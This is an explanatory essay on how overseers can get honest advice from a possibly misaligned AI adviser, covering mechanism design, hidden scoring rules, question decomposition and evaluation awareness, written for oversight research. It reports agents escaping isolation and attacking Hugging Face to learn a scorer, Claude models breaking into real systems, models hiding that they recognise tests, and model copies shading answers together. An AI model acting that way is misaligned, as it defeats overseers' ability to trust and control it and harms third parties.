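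Suppose an adviser faces five questions and a hidden formula, and would inflate every answer by a factor of 1.2. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the overseer asks for the true figures and the adviser's aims, multiplies the figures by 1.2 on the adviser's behalf, and then applies the formula. The adviser now answers honestly, but the overseer makes the same bad decision. The theorem therefore shows that an overseer can't do better merely by finding a cleverer format, not that an overseer can get good decisions out of a misaligned adviser.

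In this theory, five numbers, a one-word recommendation and a long essay are all messages. Asking for components helps only if it changes something besides the format of the answer, such as what the overseer can verify or reward. For example, asking for an incident rate helps because the overseer can check the answer against a log.

The same reasoning applies to secrecy, because the adviser treats a hidden rule as a random one. Suppose the overseer picks one of two formulas by tossing a coin and hides the result. An adviser that knows the odds will answer as it would if the overseer announced both formulas and promised to toss the coin after hearing the answer. The overseer could therefore publish everything except the result of the toss, and would gain from further secrecy only if the adviser misjudged the odds.

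If the overseer tosses a coin to decide whether to count review hours as a burden or a safeguard, however, it will use the wrong formula in half of its decisions. It can hide the sign without adding these errors only when it has a real reason to use different formulas in different cases and the adviser can't tell which case it is in. For instance, the overseer might know that reviewers in one department catch many incidents while those in another approve everything, and not reveal which department the question concerns.

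Even with commitment, the theorem establishes only that honesty is one possible equilibrium. It doesn't rule out others in which the system behaves worse.

### When the overseer can't commit

An overseer who hasn't committed to a rule will do whatever seems best after hearing the answer, and the adviser will expect this. Economists call this cheap talk, because messages carry no direct penalty and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model, in which a biased adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. A precise answer wouldn't be believable, because the adviser would always want to skew it.

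Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that, for a committee, withholding information can never make a strategy-proof procedure open to manipulation. There is no such guarantee for cheap talk: *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the overseer's private evidence makes the adviser less honest.

The right action is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1. The adviser knows which, but wants the overseer to choose an action 1/3 higher. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the one it wants. The most the adviser can credibly reveal is whether the right action is 0 or something higher. If it says "higher", the overseer chooses 3/4, the average of 1/2 and 1. When the right action is 0, the adviser's ideal is 1/3, so it prefers the 0 it gets by telling the truth to the 3/4 it would get by lying.

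Giving the overseer a private test that identifies the right action 70% of the time raises its average loss from 0.042 to 0.071. If the right action is 0 and the adviser says "higher", the test will pull the overseer's choice down to 0.5 or 0.65. Both are closer than 0 to the adviser's preferred 1/3, so the adviser lies. The overseer can no longer believe the adviser, and communication breaks down. The overseer would do better to promise not to run the test, but it would always want to break that promise after hearing the answer.

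The test also has an opposite effect, since a cautious adviser dislikes not knowing how the overseer will respond. Moreno de Barreda shows that this effect is weaker in her model. For any given adviser bias, sufficiently precise private evidence ends communication.

Uncertainty unrelated to the truth can be more helpful. Moreno de Barreda cites earlier work in which random transmission errors almost always left both sides better off, and other work in which the best mediator deliberately added noise to its reports.

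Keeping preferences hidden can also help. *Effective cheap talk with conflicting interests* (Seidmann, 1990) is an early demonstration that a receiver's private information can make communication possible. This information lets the receiver distinguish senders who rank the possible decisions the same way but differ in how they feel about gambles.

Suppose every adviser prefers wider permissions. One answer guarantees slightly wider permissions. Another leads to either full permissions or none, depending on priorities the overseer keeps secret. An adviser that would gain a great deal from full permissions takes the gamble, while one that needs only a little chooses the guaranteed option, so the answer reveals which kind of adviser it is. If the advisers knew the overseer's priorities, they would all give whichever answer led to wider permissions.

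Arrangements like this depend on exactly what each side knows. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, study a world with two possible states and a sender that, like the permissions adviser, wants the same thing whichever state is true. They find that when the receiver has a tiny amount of private information, the sender's best equilibrium survives only if it reveals nothing or sometimes reveals one of the states completely.

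### Advisers with different stakes

Splitting a question between advisers can remove the reason to lie without secrecy, if the advisers' interests differ in the right way. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a question has several dimensions and the overseer consults more than one adviser, full honesty is generally possible no matter how large the conflicts of interest are.

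Suppose the overseer has to decide how widely an agent may act and how long to keep records of its actions. One adviser wants the agent to have wide powers but doesn't care how long the records are kept. Another wants the records kept only briefly but doesn't care about the agent's powers. If the overseer asks the first adviser only about the records and the second only about the powers, neither gains anything by lying.

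The working-paper version gives a sufficient condition for the case in which two advisers report at the same time and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and its ideal point. The two ideal points must be linearly independent, meaning that the advisers' biases must not lie along the same line. Copies of one model that all want wider permissions would fail this condition, however the overseer divided the questions between them.

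The overseer in the example also has to know each adviser's interests. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies an overseer who is unsure of the strength and direction of each adviser's bias but knows the range of possible directions. Even that range may be hard to establish for an AI system whose aims are unknown.

Bergemann and colleagues get a stronger result for several AI systems by adding rewards. If the systems hold suitably different beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome by scoring each system on what it reports about the others. The researchers present this as a benchmark because it assumes the designer can give rewards of any size at no loss. An overseer would need to offer the permissions adviser something it valued more than the permissions.

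## Can a capable model work out the rule?

Hiding a formula protects the overseer only while the adviser can't reconstruct it, and critics doubt that it would stay hidden from the models that matter most. One critic objected that the proposal to disguise alignment research relies on an unlikely mix of abilities. The model would have to be clever enough to build a safety tool that fools human overseers and secretly serves the model's own aims, but not clever enough to notice what it is building. Another critic thought that models miss the purpose of such work only because they lack skill, and expected this weakness to mostly disappear once they surpass human researchers.

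The permissions example supports the critics. The first of its five questions contains the words "wider permissions". Rewording it wouldn't help much, since anyone can see that saved hours favour looser supervision and that frequent, costly or unnoticed incidents count against it. The purpose of a question is easiest to recognise in the questions that matter most to the decision.

But even a model that is skilled at deception needs information to work out the rule. If the overseer would have asked the same question however a coin landed, even a brilliant model can't tell from the question how it landed. The overseer can therefore keep the rule hidden from a capable adviser if little evidence about it reaches the adviser.

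### What the questions give away

Suppose the overseer might be using either of two rules, A or B. A model that reasons well will respond to a question by updating its odds:

odds of A after = odds of A before × P(question given A) / P(question given B)

The overseer might count hours of human review as a cost or as a safeguard, and the adviser starts out thinking these equally likely. The overseer then asks how many mistakes reviewers catch. If it would ask this 80% of the time when it treats review as a safeguard and 20% of the time when it treats review as a cost, the adviser is now 80% sure that review is a safeguard. In the earlier calculation, being 80% sure got the adviser 36% of what it wanted. If the overseer always asks both questions and ignores any answer it doesn't need, the adviser's odds stay even, however capable it is.

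This works only when the adviser doesn't already have a good guess, and general knowledge often supplies one. In the permissions example, the units alone nearly determine the formula. Hours per task times dollars per hour gives dollars per task. The chance of an incident on a task, times the share of incidents that nobody catches, times the cost of an uncaught incident, also gives dollars per task. Standard cost-benefit analysis compares the two amounts, and the natural threshold is where they are equal. An adviser that followed this reasoning would arrive at R and its threshold of 1 without having seen either. If the overseer instead required the savings to be three times the expected loss, this reasoning would not reveal the threshold, but the adviser would still know whether a higher answer to each question raises or lowers R.

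Organisations also publish their methods, and models can learn from them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into software using a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry led by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

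The agents inferred a scoring rule from the published paper about the test. They expected the scorer to check how they obtained each answer and to reject any obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Within hours, the agents found a shortcut that the real scorer would have accepted, but they believed it was useless.

Here, capable models tried to infer a hidden rule from public sources and got it wrong. Their mistake might be of some help to an overseer, since they distrusted their shortcut because of a check that didn't exist. But their uncertainty also gave them a reason to investigate, and they broke into another company's systems to do it. If an adviser can act on computers as well as answer questions, hiding the rule may give it a reason to steal the rule.

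### Learning from past decisions

An overseer who uses the same rule many times may reveal it through the results. On a logarithmic scale, the permissions formula is a weighted sum:

log R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the logarithm of one answer, and each weight w is +1 or −1. Suppose an adviser doesn't know the weights but sees the exact score that each set of answers produces. Every score then gives it one equation. In a smaller case with two weights, suppose that answers of 2 and 1 produce a score of 5, and so do answers of 1 and 3:

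2w₁ + w₂ = 5

w₁ + 3w₂ = 5

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. In general, k exact scores determine k weights if the sets of answers are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With fewer scores, infinitely many sets of weights would fit. Five exact scores would therefore reveal all five weights in the permissions formula, or six if the overseer had also added an unknown constant.

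A yes-or-no decision reveals much less, at most one bit. Five unknown signs have 32 possible combinations, so the adviser would need at least five decisions to identify them. If each of the five weights could take any of 100 values, there would be ten billion combinations, and the adviser would need at least 34 decisions. In practice it would need more, because a decision that comes out as expected reveals less than one bit. The decisions also can't reveal the absolute size of the weights, since doubling every weight and the threshold would leave every decision unchanged. But an adviser doesn't need the absolute size if its only goal is to get a "yes".

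Evidence that the adviser can't see slows it down further. Suppose this evidence typically moves the score by 1 on the logarithmic scale, while the adviser's own answer to a question varies by about 0.5 from case to case. After n scores, the adviser's estimate of that answer's weight has a standard error of roughly

1 / (0.5 × √n).

The adviser would need about 16 scores before a weight of 1 was two standard errors above zero. It wouldn't have to lie to learn this, because honest answers also vary from case to case.

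*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) studies how much a designer can gain from a secret once agents learn from their results. In one example, demand for a good is equally likely to be low or high, and the seller knows which. The buyer values the good at either 0.5 or 1, with a one-third chance of the higher value when demand is low and a two-thirds chance when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high, but the buyer has to agree to the deal before finding out which applies.

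A buyer who values the good at 1 puts the chance of high demand at two-thirds, and so expects to pay 1. A buyer who values it at 0.5 puts the chance at one-third, and so expects to pay 0.5. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller collects the good's entire average value of 0.75. This works only once, because after the first purchase the buyer knows which price applies and will keep accepting the good if it is free but refuse to pay 1.5 again.

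Doval and Smolin prove that if the secret doesn't directly affect how much agents value each outcome, the designer can do no better in the long run than full openness. Here, the seller's best open policy is to charge 0.5 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, for an average of about 0.58. More generally, anything a designer can achieve with a single agent and a fixed mechanism, it can also achieve by first disclosing some information about the secret and then applying a rule that depends only on the agent's report.

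Doval and Smolin show that the designer can't hide the secret any more easily by making the rule depend on what has happened so far. Such a rule can still help, because it lets the designer punish an agent that makes certain reports too often. For instance, an overseer who knew that incident rates were low in half of all periods could become suspicious of an adviser that reported low rates in 90% of them.

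These results assume an infinitely patient agent that observes its own outcomes, and a secret that never changes. If an overseer has permanently decided whether review counts as a drawback or a safeguard, an adviser that keeps seeing the results will eventually find out, and the overseer should plan as if the adviser already knew. But if the right treatment varies by department and the adviser can't tell which department a question concerns, it can learn from past decisions only how often each rule applies.

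Learning also requires memory. A fresh copy that answers one question and never sees the result can't learn the rule by trial and error. To prevent it from learning the rule in other ways, the overseer has to keep past decisions out of any files the copy can search and out of the data used to train its successors. Some decisions are almost impossible to hide. For example, an agent will discover whether it has wider permissions the next time it tries to use them.

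### A field experiment on gaming a hidden rule

Lenders in Kenya often decide on small loans by applying a formula to data about how applicants use their phones. They keep the formulas secret, and borrowers try to game them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test how much the secrecy helps.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted. In one challenge, people could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a high income. The researchers first recorded people's ordinary habits and then paid them to change one behaviour at a time, which showed how easy each was to change.

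In the last stage, Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people to a hidden or a disclosed rule. People with a hidden rule learned only what the app was trying to predict and how much they could earn. The others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to see how much different behaviour would earn them. To limit learning from earlier weeks, the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule after showing them a rule for the same outcome.

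The formula for income rewarded people for making calls and penalised them for sending texts.

| | Calls made | Texts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each one | +0.6 cents | −0.4 cents |
| Change in behaviour with the rule hidden | −4.7 | +12.5 |
| Change in behaviour with the rule disclosed | +13.7 | −17.5 |

These four changes are too imprecise to mean much individually, but the pattern was similar across all the rules the researchers tested. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the direction that paid more when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Disclosure also made the standard formulas' errors 23% larger, so secrecy did protect them.

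The people facing a hidden rule were in effect guessing the signs of its weights, and they did no better than chance. This isn't surprising for formulas built from weak correlations. Few people would guess that high earners send fewer texts, and a larger model with ten measures of phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The permissions formula, however, is built from reasons for and against a decision, so its signs are obvious. An overseer could make them harder to guess by using quantities with no apparent connection to permissions, but would then have trouble justifying those quantities.

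The participants also had only a week for each challenge and modest sums at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day.

The researchers' own remedy was to give less weight to behaviour that people could easily change, which doesn't rely on secrecy. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during the working day, and the adjusted income formula cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters. Across all the outcomes, the adjusted formulas' errors after disclosure were only 9.3% larger than the standard formulas' errors when those formulas were kept secret. Similarly, an overseer could give less weight to answers that an adviser can easily slant, such as the cost of an uncaught incident,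 and more to its own estimates of those quantities.

A common alternative is to keep the formula secret and re-estimate it as people's behaviour changes. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this did almost as well as the adjusted formulas after about four rounds, but then got worse. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives an artificial example in which the process needs about a thousand rounds to come close. An overseer who keeps changing a secret formula may therefore make bad decisions for a long time.

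### What models notice about their situation

Most of the evidence on whether AI models can infer a hidden purpose concerns whether they can tell when they are being tested. Recent models have become better at recognising tests and less likely to mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which they mentioned being evaluated without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An overseer who only looked for such remarks would have concluded that it was easier to hide a test from the newer model.

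This is also hard to find out by examining a model's internal activity. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then tested three families of methods that had no information about what the sign meant, and none could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity.

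*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A simple statistical classifier applied to the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two findings are compatible because test prompts tend to read differently from ordinary ones, so a classifier can sort them even if the model hasn't concluded that a particular prompt is a test.

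Donnelly and colleagues' section sign also gives some idea of which clues matter. In the table, the model either had no information about the setting or read that it was in an evaluation.

| Type of prompt | Marked with no information | Marked when told it was an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Difficult reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% | 83.3% |
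| Conversations with real users (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B nearly always recognised exam questions as tests but rarely recognised the harmful requests as tests, although they also came from one. It marked about one in seven real conversations as evaluations, though some of those users may have been testing the model they were talking to. Neutral wording can therefore hide a prompt's purpose from a model like this, but a single sentence of context can reveal it. The leading models are much more capable and may need fewer clues.

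An adviser that infers a purpose won't necessarily act on it. The studies that Donnelly and colleagues review disagree about how much recognising a test matters. In a 2025 study, adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. In a 2026 study, doing so had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Lynch and colleagues provide more direct evidence that some models do act on a purpose. They found that models gave wrong labels because of how the labels would be used. But models have often missed the purpose of a task that someone had split into harmless-looking parts.

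Models can also misread evidence in plain view. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. An internal research model investigated at length and at first concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet.

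Mythos 5 seems to have been able to interpret the evidence correctly, so its mistake may not mean that even a strong model would fail to work out a hidden formula. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies without the earlier context, they were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. The original copy had a task to finish, and treating the system as simulated gave it a justification for continuing. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model still kept going, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

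It is also not certain that Mythos 5 was mistaken about its situation. Anthropic initially said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but later decided it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. An overseer would face the same difficulty with an adviser that seemed not to understand a question's purpose.

The overseer could measure how much a set of questions reveals about the formula by showing them to several other models and asking them to guess it. If they usually got the signs right, the overseer should assume that the adviser could too. If they failed, that would be weaker evidence that the adviser couldn't, because it might have more information about the overseer or a stronger incentive to keep trying.

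### Separate copies with the same aim

Suppose the overseer gives each of the five permissions questions to a separate copy of the adviser, and every copy is optimizing for wider permissions. No copy needs access to the others' answers, because each can work out whether a higher or lower answer to its own question favors wider permissions. If every copy shades its answer in that direction by a factor of 1.2, R rises to 1.87, the same value as if a single adviser had planned all five answers.

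The two 2026 incidents suggest that copies of a model can act alike in similar situations without communicating. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In OpenAI's incident, METR found that many of the agents with impossible tasks had started looking for ways to cheat before they discovered one another. Neither case involved copies slanting their advice.

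Separation does make it harder for the copies to choose how far to shade. If all five know that the honest ratio is 0.75 and that the others will join in, shading by 6% each is enough to push the ratio above 1. If only three join in, even 10% each leaves it just below 1. A copy that doesn't know what the others will do may therefore shade by more than it needs to, which makes it easier to catch.

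Lying would be harder for the copies if the best lie depended on what the others said. For example, the overseer could ask two copies for the incident rate and refuse wider permissions unless their answers were within 5% of each other. To lie successfully, the copies would have to understate the rate by nearly the same amount. Copies of one model might still manage this, because each could work out what it would do in the other's place.

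Decoy questions alone don't prevent shared shading. If lying carries no penalty, every copy can shade every question that might affect permissions, whether or not the answer counts. Decoys help if the overseer already knows their answers and can use them as checks. They can also help if similar questions feed into decisions where the copies would benefit from shading the other way. Suppose a high incident rate sometimes leads the overseer to give the agent better tools, which the copies also want. A copy that can't tell which decision its answer will affect doesn't know whether to overstate or understate the rate. For this to work, the decision about tools has to be real, or at least believable.

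Neutral wording has a different drawback. The overseer could ask how many tasks somebody later had to correct, rather than how many led to incidents. That question is less obviously about permissions, but the answer would include spelling mistakes as well as deleted databases. To work out the incident rate, the overseer would also need to know what share of the corrections were serious, and finding out might require another revealing question.

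Using different models is more promising if their aims differ. Suppose the overseer asks three models for the incident rate and uses the middle answer. Two honest models report 0.0019 and 0.0022, and a misaligned one reports 0.0014. The middle answer is 0.0019, which raises R only to 0.79. The middle answer can't fall outside the range of the two honest answers, however extreme the misaligned model's answer is. But if a second model shares the misaligned model's aim and reports 0.0013 instead of 0.0019, the middle answer becomes 0.0014 and R rises to 1.07.

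The overseer can't assume that different models will have different aims. The agents in OpenAI's test came from several models, though the same company had built them all. Agents that found the message board could persuade one another to help.

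## Are conclusions built from components as accurate?

Splitting a question into components can give an overseer a worse answer even when the adviser is honest, because each component has its own error and combining them carries every error into the conclusion. But an adviser may know much more about the parts of a question than about the whole, so splitting can also replace one large error with several small ones.

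### How the errors add up

Suppose each of the five answers in the permissions example typically misses the truth by 0.3 on the scale of natural logarithms, as in the earlier test for shading. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the logarithm of R is

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67,

or about a factor of two. Asking for components is therefore more accurate only if a direct estimate of R would typically be wrong by more than that. In general, k equally uncertain components beat a direct estimate if each one's error is smaller than the direct error divided by √k. With five components, each has to be less than about 45% as uncertain as the whole.

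The honest ratio of 0.75 is close enough to 1 for this to matter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, five honest answers will produce a ratio above 1, and therefore a wrong "yes", about 33% of the time. A direct estimate with a typical error of 0.4 would give a wrong "yes" about 24% of the time. The overseer could reduce this difference by taking the hours saved and the value of an hour from its own records. If those two figures were exact, the rate for the components would fall to about 29%.

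The total error grows if the individual errors tend to push R in the same direction. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means all five always push R in the same direction by the same amount.

| Correlation between the five errors | Typical error in R |
|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 2.0 |
| 0.2 | factor of 2.5 |
| 0.5 | factor of 3.2 |
| 1 | factor of 4.5 |

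An honest adviser that is too optimistic about AI agents would make correlated errors, because it would overestimate the savings and underestimate every risk. An adviser that overestimated all five quantities by 20% would distort R much less. Two of the errors would raise R and three would lower it, so R would be only 17% too low.

Weighted averages are more forgiving than products. An adviser can estimate the probability of an event A by considering a related event B:

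P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that next week will be busy, a 60% chance of an incident in a busy week, and a 20% chance of one in a quiet week. The overall chance of an incident is 40%. If each of the three estimates is typically off by ten percentage points, and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by only about eight points.

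Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a general expression for the random error in probability estimates built from components. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested the method with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. The estimates built from components were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered the questionnaire again.

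Ravinder, in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, similarly found less random error when people scored options on several attributes and added up the scores than when they rated each option overall. But according to *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements*, adding attributes beyond about ten does little to reduce the error, and positive correlation between attributes increases it.

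### Splitting questions for people

Psychologists have also tested splitting an estimate into parts that are multiplied and divided, as in the permissions formula. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave estimation problems to 151 students at the Wharton School. One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the parts: the population, the size of a family, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour.

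Estimates built from parts were significantly more accurate than direct estimates in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. Of the students who estimated American tobacco production directly, 64% were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who estimated the parts. Splitting helped most with the questions students knew least about. It barely helped with the number of families in the United States, where the typical direct estimate was already within a factor of 1.4.

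Almost two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, concluded that the method was less widely useful than the earlier work had suggested. They gave ten problems to 280 people, again comparing direct estimates with estimates built from components. These are seven of the ten problems, with the factor by which the average estimate was wrong.

| Quantity | Direct | Split |
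|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or above. It increased the error for three of the four small quantities, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant by itself. Each part of that problem was as hard to estimate as the total. People disagreed about each part just as much, and their errors weren't independent.

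The large gains came from preventing very large errors. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of the split estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. An overseer deciding whether R is 0.75 or 1.05 needs precision more than protection against a 93-fold error. MacGregor and Armstrong also attribute much of the benefit to people's difficulty with very large numbers, which a capable AI model is less likely to have. These experiments may therefore overstate how much splitting would improve an AI system's accuracy.

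They advise trying an important question both ways on a small group and keeping the direct version if its answers vary less. An overseer could do the same with several AI models, preferably on past decisions with known results, since models can agree and still be wrong. The test can also compare different ways of splitting a question. Mosleh and Bier (1992) point out in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that both the number of parts and the method of recombining them can significantly change an estimate.

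### Keeping a place for overall judgment

Overall judgment can still be useful after a question is split into components. In 1956, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army, where interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. Kahneman had the interviewers score six traits separately instead, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction.

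In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony adapt this method to company decisions and call it the mediating assessments protocol. A board considering an acquisition, for example, first chooses a few attributes to assess. The people who rate one attribute try not to be influenced by the other ratings, and nobody discusses the deal as a whole until every rating is in. This makes it harder for an early impression to influence later judgments. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol thought it had led to several better investments, but measuring the effect would take years.

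Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the attributes fixed weights, partly because doing so leaves no room for interactions between them. The permissions formula has this weakness. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.1% chance of an incident that would cost $20,000 if nobody caught it, and the other half have a 0.3% chance of one that would cost $80,000. The averages across tasks are 0.2% and $50,000, the same as the honest figures in the formula. But the tasks with likelier incidents also have costlier ones, so the expected loss is $52 per task instead of $40. Two advisers who each supplied an average would miss this, though someone considering the tasks as a whole might notice it.

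If the adviser is untrusted, the overseer has to make the final overall judgment or give it to someone trusted, because asking the adviser to make it would mean asking for the conclusion again. The protocol also conceals nothing, since each rating measures how strongly the evidence supports or weighs against the deal. It improves accuracy by separating the assessments and delaying the verdict, and an overseer can do both with a published rule.

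### Pooling what several advisers know

Splitting can also help when an overseer consults several honest advisers who have noticed different things. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) compares voting on each reason with voting directly on the decision. The committee members it studies all want the correct decision, unlike the members with private aims in the earlier tenure example.

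Voting on the reasons can provably always do at least as well as voting on the decision. Each member can mark the reasons in a pattern that leads to the "yes" or "no" they would have given on the decision, so the committee reaches the same result. A vote on the decision can't always reproduce the result of a vote on the reasons, because a single "yes" or "no" doesn't show which reasons a member found convincing.

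In the paper's numerical example, three members should approve a proposal if at least two of three reasons hold. There is a 40% chance that only the first and third reasons hold. When that happens, each member has a 50% chance of recognising both, a 25% chance of recognising only the first and a 25% chance of recognising only the third. In every other case, all the members correctly recognise which reasons hold.

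Suppose they vote honestly on the decision. In the difficult case, each member votes "no" half the time, so the majority wrongly rejects the proposal half the time and 20% of all decisions are wrong. The members can do slightly better by sometimes voting "yes" after seeing only one of the two reasons. They can't do this every time, because there is also a 30% chance that only one of those reasons holds. At best, they are wrong 17.2% of the time.

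If they vote honestly on the reasons instead, they are wrong 12.5% of the time. A member who misses the third reason still votes correctly on the first. On de Clippel and Eliaz's scale, where a wrong decision counts as a loss of 0.5, this improves on the best direct voting by 0.0235.

For large groups, the gain is almost always small, because a large group voting directly will also nearly always be right. The theorem also assumes that members adjust their votes to account for how the others are voting. De Clippel and Eliaz note that in earlier work, which assumes everyone reports an honest opinion, either method can be better, depending on how reliable the members' information is about each reason.

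An overseer might consult three or five models, which is few enough for the difference to matter. The overseer should then consider combining the models' answers to each component before applying the rule, instead of counting their recommendations. This advantage disappears with only one model because there are no answers to combine.

### When a model answers each question alone

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what happens when an AI model answers each part of a question without seeing the rest. The model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. That question splits into what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is, how big such a dog is and how big a kangaroo's pouch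 is.

The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question into smaller ones. In the first, the model wrote and answered the smaller questions within a single conversation. In the second, it answered each smaller question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers.

They also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they planted a mistake in the reasoning. A model that relies on its reasoning should then change its answer more often than one that ignores it. In another, they included a wrong answer suggested by the user and checked whether the model followed the suggestion without admitting it.

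| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Answers that changed after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% |
| Smaller questions in one conversation | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| Smaller questions answered separately | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% |

Splitting the questions within one conversation reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Answering the parts separately lowered it by about four percentage points, but it stayed above the 79.7% the model scored when it was given worked examples and answered directly. After a wrong suggestion, the separate answers gave the most accurate results, probably because the model answered the parts without being shown the suggestion. It was still shown the suggestion when it combined the answers, which may explain why accuracy fell at all.

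The model also relied more on its written reasoning when it answered the parts separately. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning short at different points and found that the model needed more of it to settle on its final answer. This helps an overseer who wants to check the steps. But the biases in the experiment came from the prompt, and answering the parts separately would not remove an aim that the model brought to every question.

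Some of the lost accuracy came from badly written questions. The model sometimes wrote a question that nobody could answer without more context, got no answer, and repeated it. At other times, the separate answers supported more than one choice.

The model is several generations old, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But missing context can mislead even a much better model, and hiding a question's purpose makes the problem worse. Suppose the overseer removes any mention of wider permissions and asks, "What is the chance of an incident on one task?" An honest adviser might consult the log and correctly report 0.001, the rate under the present permissions. The formula needs the rate under wider permissions, which is 0.002. The overseer therefore calculates a ratio of 1.5 instead of 0.75 and widens the permissions.

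The overseer can fix this by specifying the conditions, as in "What would the chance be if nobody had to approve the agent's actions?", but this reveals the purpose of the question. Asking about several possible arrangements and ignoring most of the answers would reveal less. However, that takes more work, and the overseer still has to think of the right arrangement to include.

### Who chooses the components

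An overseer who knows a field well may be able to write precise questions about it. In a less familiar field, the overseer may need help deciding what to ask, and a model that answers precise questions well might still be bad at identifying which questions matter.

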